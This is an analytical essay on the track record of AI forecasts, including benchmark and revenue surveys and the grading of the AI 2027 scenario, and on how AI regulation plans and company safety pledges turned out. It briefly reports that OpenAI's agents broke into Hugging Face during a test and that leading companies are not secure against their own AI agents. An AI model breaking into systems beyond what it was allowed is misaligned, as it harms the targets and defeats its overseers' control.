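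Across the whole set of questions, two simple rules did at least as well as the individual forecasters: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have done terribly on the AI tests, so for AI the result supports only trend extrapolation. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend.

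By 2025, forecasts of test scores were much more accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. Most found the survey through the X account or newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecaster expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a higher number means that AI improved faster than expected. Gains are measured from the score OpenAI's o3 model had reached at the end of 2024, where there was one.

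| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

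In forecasting Cybench results, some respondents misjudged companies rather than the technology. They expected AI developers to keep quiet about high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others hadn't looked at the trend.

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five benchmarks for which forecasts were too high. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An AI with no prior knowledge of the answers would have struggled to reach 88%, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the forecasting error.

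Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher FrontierMath scores than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole survey. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores indicate progress toward human-level AI.

The institute's current panel, LEAP, may be repeating the errors of 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes low median forecasts for benchmarks, though the panellists disagree widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. The panel's forecast of a 3.4-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 provides an early check on its accuracy. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that the best models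 can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even if that is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon could be 8 to 10 hours, so the panel's forecast was probably much too low. But Todd calculated his figure from a capability index, and METR hasn't measured it.

### Revenue, danger ratings and public concern

The same 421 people were less accurate about revenue than about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI now puts at about $6.4 billion. That explains only a small part of the error, because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which even people who expected rapid AI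 progress did not predict.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models: 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They doubted that a chatbot could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts' average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework, which is a risk when forecasters rely on a company to settle a question.

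Public concern rose less than respondents expected. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans had named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the median forecast was that 2% would do so by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some respondents had predicted more than 5% because they thought AI would have visibly disrupted jobs by then.

### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

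A detailed scenario contains dozens of predictions, which makes it harder to grade than a survey. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the quantitative ones in *AI 2027* with a "pace of progress" ratio:

pace = months the scenario allowed ÷ months it actually took

*AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In its scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

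OpenAI was only four months late, a smaller miss than this ratio suggests. If the scenario had allowed 20 months and OpenAI had taken 24, the same delay would have given a pace of 0.83. A given delay lowers the ratio much more when the predicted date is soon after publication, so early grades may understate the pace.

The main results from the February 2026 grading were uneven.

| Item | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
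|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Two possible curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the other |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The time horizon has two results because the team had published a graph with a mistake. AI was well behind the curve on that graph but on schedule compared with a typical curve from the forecasting model itself. Investment in computing power was also mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

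Their overall figure was roughly 65%. They averaged across categories because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. That is a sensible reason, but a plain average of the fifteen gives 75% and the median is 84%, so a grader with different priorities could have reported a figure nearly 20 points higher from the same evidence.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, a milestone 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months to reach, and at 60% it would take about 33. Those intervals end in mid-2027 and early 2028, the dates AI Futures Project gives for the Automated Coder at those speeds. The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same, which fits poorly with the scenario's main claim that progress will accelerate.

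In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%, up from 65%. Part of the rise may come from changes in grading rather than faster progress. The group had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which *AI 2027* had done badly, and had started to grade AI inside companies separately from AI sold to the public.

The forecasters have struggled most with uplift. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a member of the grading team discusses a score of just 17% for this item. The score was low mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been at the time of publication. For example, if they had thought uplift was 1.2x and would reach 1.4x, but the true figures were 1.0x and 1.2x, the gain would match the forecast, yet comparing the final figure with the original starting estimate would show no progress. The AI Futures Project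 says this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh, and that it badly wants better data.

By November the same quantity, AI's acceleration of research, had become the scenario's biggest success. Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027* if METR was right about Anthropic. The world would then have covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, about 1.26 times the predicted pace. But this grade covers one item at one company, so it doesn't replace the August average. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can check Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation for access. The item's grade rose from 17% to well over 100% in nine months, so it was probably never measured well enough to grade.

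The scenario's financial predictions for 2026 have also had mixed results. In the scenario, a leading company had $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July. But Bloomberg reported that in late September OpenAI was still seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

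Naam grades the scenario much more severely. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. However, the scenario's task lengths were on METR's scale, so he is partly comparing two different measures. Specialists may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain up to a factor of ten. That would still leave a large gap, and anyone who read the scenario as a forecast of unsupervised work in 2026 would have been far wrong.

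### Governments and rivals in the scenarios

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about technology than about politics. It predicted that Chinese models would be six months behind, which is close to the gap of about seven months on the Epoch index. It also predicted that China would begin to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project counts this as a miss because it thinks it would have heard if the merging had begun.

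In the story, the leading company is also secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by this point. After the break-ins of 2026, the group doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic meets that standard, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. Companies might rate better if the assessment covered only the theft of model weights.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows a similar split. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its admirers credit him with foreseeing AI that reasons step by step, $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. But the scenario also gave AI-written propaganda a large role, and Second Thoughts quotes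 a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

Alexander was a friendly reader who later worked with Kokotajlo, and he based his verdict on his impression rather than a scoring rule. The prediction was still impressive, but it was easier to make than the one in *AI 2027* because it mostly extended existing trends and didn't have to describe a world in which AI does the research.

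### Predictions with a one-year deadline

Nathan Benaich's annual review has the longest public record of graded AI forecasts. According to State of AI Report (2026), it has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. In a partial hit, the direction was right but a specific condition failed, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

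These figures don't show whether the forecasters are good, because the forecasters choose their own questions and give no probabilities. Getting half right would be impressive if each event had seemed 20% likely beforehand, but poor if each had seemed 80% likely. The State of AI Report says most of its predictions are about unusual events, which is a fair defence, but its forecasters also chose which unusual events to write about.

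Predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment scores are only suggestive because each is based on four predictions, and turning a single miss into a hit would raise either score to 63%.

The explanations for the misses are more useful than the percentages. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. It recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training one model also came true after the deadline. In other misses, the report predicted the right trend but named the wrong company, as with AI that runs on Apple's devices.

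### Which quantities people misjudge

| Quantity | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Test scores | Much too low in 2021 and 2022, roughly right for 2025 |
| Company revenue | Too low |
| Computing power | Roughly right, though the largest training runs are hard to observe |
| Use at work | Right about the arrival of AI agents, too high on the length of work they can do alone |
| Reactions of the public and governments | Too strong or too soon |
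| Deals and investment | Often right in direction but too early |

Forecasters seem to do best when a few companies are steadily pushing a measurable number upward. They seem to do worse on public opinion and Chinese policy, which depend on what millions of people or a few officials decide to care about and don't necessarily change as AI improves. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but become useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him but points out that revenue grew faster than either group expected.

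The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but badly overestimated green technology, so their general level of optimism about technology can't explain these errors. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

How a longer time horizon affects a forecast's accuracy depends on what is being predicted. Someone who expects revenue to triple each year when it grows 4.8x is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 6.6 after four. When the forecast is that something will happen by a deadline, a longer period can help, as it would have with the prediction about chips. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied a Metaculus tournament on AI and found no strong evidence that forecasts of about two years did worse than those of under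 one year. However, Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in that tournament, so there was little accuracy for the longer forecasts to lose.

### Bias or too much confidence?

There is some evidence that forecasters are biased towards slow progress. Steinhardt's forecasters, the participants in the 2022 tournament and the people who forecast revenue all guessed too low, and Zvi notes that even METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. If this bias were the only problem, forecasters could correct for it by moving every date earlier.

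Revisions can also be evidence of bias in forecasts. An unbiased forecaster revises in both directions, because if she expected to move her date earlier, she should do so now. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* estimates that expert medians for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. That looks like people repeatedly correcting the same mistake, although the comparison mixes different groups and definitions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so its forecasts don't show this pattern.

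But a bias towards predicting slow progress can't explain why people overestimated SWE-bench scores, public concern and China's response, or why *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Moving every forecast towards faster change would have made these errors worse.

Forecasts can miss in both directions because their ranges are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, shows how to detect this before anyone knows the answers. He asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, requesting a range for each that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, no possible result would fall inside more than half of the ranges, even though readers could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expect AGI soon and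 among those who think AI is a fad.

This is strong evidence about his readers. If their errors follow a bell curve, a "90%" range that contains the answer half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The people who build forecasting models may set better ranges, or at least differ more from one another. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder in August 2026 ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's range is clearly wide enough, but it is of little help to a government planning for 2029.

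Bias and overconfidence both seem to explain part of the error in past forecasts. Forecasters have been biased on particular quantities, especially revenue and early test scores, and overconfident about nearly everything. Wider ranges are the safer correction because they help even when nobody knows whether the next forecast will be too high or too low.

### Limits of the record

Few forecasts have been graded, and many of those succeed or fail together. Epoch notes that an AI that does well on one of the survey's five tests usually does well on the others, so the tests provide fewer than five independent checks on the forecasts.

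Forecasters often grade their own predictions. Benaich, Lifland and Kokotajlo publish their reasons, so outsiders can object, but they also chose the questions and the scoring rule. The AI Futures Project also helped write Epoch's analysis of the 2025 survey. I found no sign of dishonest grading, and the groups report embarrassing misses, but a neutral grader might have kept the predictions that the August review removed.

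Successful forecasters also attract more attention. Suppose 50 people each publish a five-year scenario, and each has a 5% chance of being broadly right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and that person will probably become famous while the others are forgotten. Kokotajlo may be more skilled than these hypothetical forecasters, but one good scenario isn't enough to prove it.

Skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Cotra, now at METR, came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. Mother Jones reports her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her survey result is a reason to listen to her, but it comes from forecasts of ordinary progress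 over twelve months.

Zvi argues that past forecasting failures matter less than what happens next. He is right that a bad forecast in 2025 doesn't weaken the evidence from late 2026. The record still helps in deciding how far to trust forecasters' ranges, but nobody has yet graded a forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research.

More forecasts can be scored soon. The questions in the AI Futures Project's 2026 survey with AI Digest cover uplift, test scores, revenue and public opinion, and close at the end of December. Carlini's first questions resolve in 2027. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

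## How past plans and promises of AI regulation turned out

Forecasters and governments have often expected governments to respond to AI sooner than they did. Most of the best-known AI governance plans of 2023 and 2024 set target dates that have now passed.

### An executive order that met its deadlines

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. This one set 150 requirements and led the government to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results.

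A year later, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due so far on schedule. But Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* found public evidence of completion for only 49 of the 69 requirements due within 180 days. Another 11 were in progress, and there was no conclusive evidence on the other nine. Agencies may have finished some of that work without publishing it. A government watchdog also found that agencies had fully met 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024, according to GovExec (2024).

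Axios (July 2024) suggested that a Trump administration would find Biden's AI executive order much harder to repeal if agencies had already done most of the work. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order as one of 78 items. Three days later, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), Trump set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under it.

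Completed work lasted only where it no longer needed the president's support. The government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, but the Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports from developers.

Trump's agencies have a mixed record on deadlines, including those for deregulation. His January 2025 order asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the plan came out one day late. His December 2025 order against state AI laws gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to publish guidance on consumer protection and a review of "onerous" state laws. AESOP Academy (2026), citing Axios, reported that neither had appeared by late April. The Federal Trade Commission released its draft statement in July.

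### Three laws that nobody passed

In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They had first held nine forums with outside experts (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). According to MeriTalk, the senators set out eight priorities in the roadmap and called for a national privacy law and $32 billion a year in federal AI funding.

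Schumer wanted separate bills instead of one large package, and Axios (2024) reported a bipartisan goal of passing some by the end of the year. Fortune (2024) said the senators had "punted" on regulation. An analyst at Georgetown University told GZERO Media that Congress was unlikely to pass anything comprehensive that year.

The sceptics were right. Congress passed a narrow law in 2025 against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, but no comprehensive AI law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. He will therefore get a second chance in January, two years after the original goal.

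Britain's Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. A draft bill was due by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in autumn 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece in favour of legislation. Neither had appeared by spring 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on the bill after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

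Davé (2026) notes in *AI Report Card Update!* that within a year the British government carried out 38 of the 50 recommendations in its plan for AI-driven growth, but only half of the recommendations on regulation.

In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, China's State Council listed a general AI law among the drafts it was preparing to send to the national legislature. The 2025 plan replaced it with a looser reference to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Such a listing was always a weak commitment, and officials probably also found that their narrower rules were enough.

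### Two state laws that came back weaker

California's SB 1047 got further. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

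California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year after SB 1047's first duties would have begun.

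The year's delay mattered less than the legislature's removal of the shutdown and audit requirements, neither of which is in SB 53. Tam's *United States* describes the Illinois audits as annual and independent. They will start two years later than SB 1047's would have.

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before then. They couldn't agree on a rewrite at a special session in August 2025, so they delayed the law to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a weaker one.

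### Promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would deal with severe risks. Four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks, according to METR. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft by the summit and didn't finish it until August.

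The twelve companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the promise covered most of the leading American models. The promise was also easy to keep, because each company wrote its own framework and could revise it later. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, which may be the most lasting result of the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment and relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

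Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If the most careful company stopped, it could no longer study the most capable models, and less careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for.

Critics replied that a promise to pause only when well ahead offers little protection, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was understandable, but he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

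Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the pledge. Anthropic postponed its next model's main training in November 2026, so dropping the pledge hasn't stopped it from slowing down, but outsiders now have less idea of when it would.

### Promises and outcomes compared

| Plan | Due | Outcome | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
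| US executive order, 2023 | Over 100 tasks by October 2024 | White House reported all done; revoked January 2025 | None |
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | AI bills by end of 2024 | One narrow law in 2025, nothing comprehensive | 23 months so far |
| UK frontier AI bill, 2024 | Draft by end of 2024 | No draft | 23 months so far |
| China's general AI law, 2023 | Draft in preparation in 2023 and 2024 | Dropped from the 2025 plan | No new date |
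| California SB 1047, 2024 | January 2025 | Vetoed; narrower law began January 2026 | 12 months |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | February 2026 | Postponed, then replaced | Never took effect |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025 | 12 of 20 companies had published by March 2025 | Eight companies late or never published |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | No end date | Dropped February 2026 | Lasted 29 months |
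| US order on state AI laws, 2025 | March 2026 | Consumer protection draft in July | About four months |

The table lists well-known plans that had a stated date or a clear commitment, and most are American. Plans often become well known because people fight over them, while rules that start quietly on time, such as the EU's first bans in February 2025 and China's labelling rules that September, get less attention. The table therefore makes delay look more common than it is.

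### What causes the delays

A change of government mainly threatens rules that a leader can cancel alone, such as the executive order. It explains few of the other failures. The Senate missed its goal before Trump took office. In Britain, the party that promised a bill has governed ever since. In California the same governor vetoed one bill and signed the next, and in Colorado the same governor signed the original law and oversaw its postponement.

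The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, officially because technical standards were missing. Missing standards can't explain why Britain never published a draft bill or why Congress never voted on most of its bills, since neither had reached the stage where standards matter.

Lobbying is harder to test as a cause of delay because companies lobby over almost every AI law, including those that pass. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes growing pressure from business groups before the EU proposed its delay. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law, which were both postponed, cover thousands of ordinary businesses, while California's SB 53, which started on time, covers a few very large developers. Laws may be delayed more often when they affect more companies, but two postponed laws are too few to be sure.

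Competition between countries also seems to matter. Davé blames a "Washington effect" for Britain's inaction, arguing that American caution about regulation makes other governments reluctant to act. Within the United States, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

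Federal pressure hasn't stopped every state from regulating frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted oversight of it. All three have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a Republican White House has less influence there than in Republican-led Utah.

### Incidents can speed things up

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the break-in that prompted it, which began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill applies to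 systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Britain moved faster because it already had a cyber security bill in Parliament. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised on 12 October to strengthen it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new power, timetable or duty on developers. A week later, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The frontier AI bill, by contrast, has gone 29 months without a draft.

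People disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would create very broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers the amendment too weak because it lets the government gather information after an incident but leaves near misses to voluntary reporting. When an MP asked what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an example. The amendment's effect will depend heavily on the detailed regulations, which will come only after a consultation with industry.

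Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments linked to legal powers for the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government and now relies on voluntary access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked foreign testers from seeing the latest models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the campaign group ControlAI drafted a separate bill to ban superintelligence. That bill has little chance of passing without government support.

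By early December, neither the British bill nor the American ones had become law. The agent break-ins show that incidents can lead to proposals within days or months, but not yet that they can bring new laws into force.

Two other cases ended in binding rules. At the start of 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot caused an outcry by making fake undressed pictures of real people. The EU then added a ban on this to the same amending law that postponed its high-risk duties, and the ban took effect in December. In the United States, reports emerged on 29 October that American intelligence had concerns about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting such chips through foreign data centres. The timing suggests the scandal helped bring about the rule, though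 the department may already have been working on it.

In both cases officials could act quickly because either a law was already under negotiation or an agency could act without Congress. An incident seems to help regulation much less when legislators have to start from scratch.

### What this suggests for 2027 to 2029

Start dates set in law have been much more reliable than promises to write laws. Four of six prominent examples started on time: the EU's first bans, its rules for general-purpose models, China's labelling rules and California's SB 53. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's law did not. None of the three laws planned in the US Senate, Britain and China appeared on time.

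A simple way to turn such small counts into probabilities is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each. This gives a law with a start date about a 63% chance of starting on time, and a promised law 20%. These figures are only starting points. The chance should be much higher for New York's law, due on 1 January 2027, because it is weeks away and covers only large developers. It should probably be lower for the EU's December 2027 duties, because they have already been delayed once and affect many businesses.

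The announced date of a promised law is best treated as the earliest likely one. Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Leaders could well sign a statement of principles that year, but binding duties by 2029 would also need laws in each country. An American president could issue an executive order much sooner, but the next president could revoke it in January 2029.

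The cases aren't independent, which is the weakest part of this inference. Trump's return to office ended one plan and put pressure on several others, so the cases may amount to fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence.

Conditions have also changed since most of these plans failed. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates in November. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, so more states could pass laws like California's before Congress acts. An incident worse than the Hugging Face attack could speed up legislation further, though legislators in a hurry may again write rules that fail to cover the incident that alarmed them.
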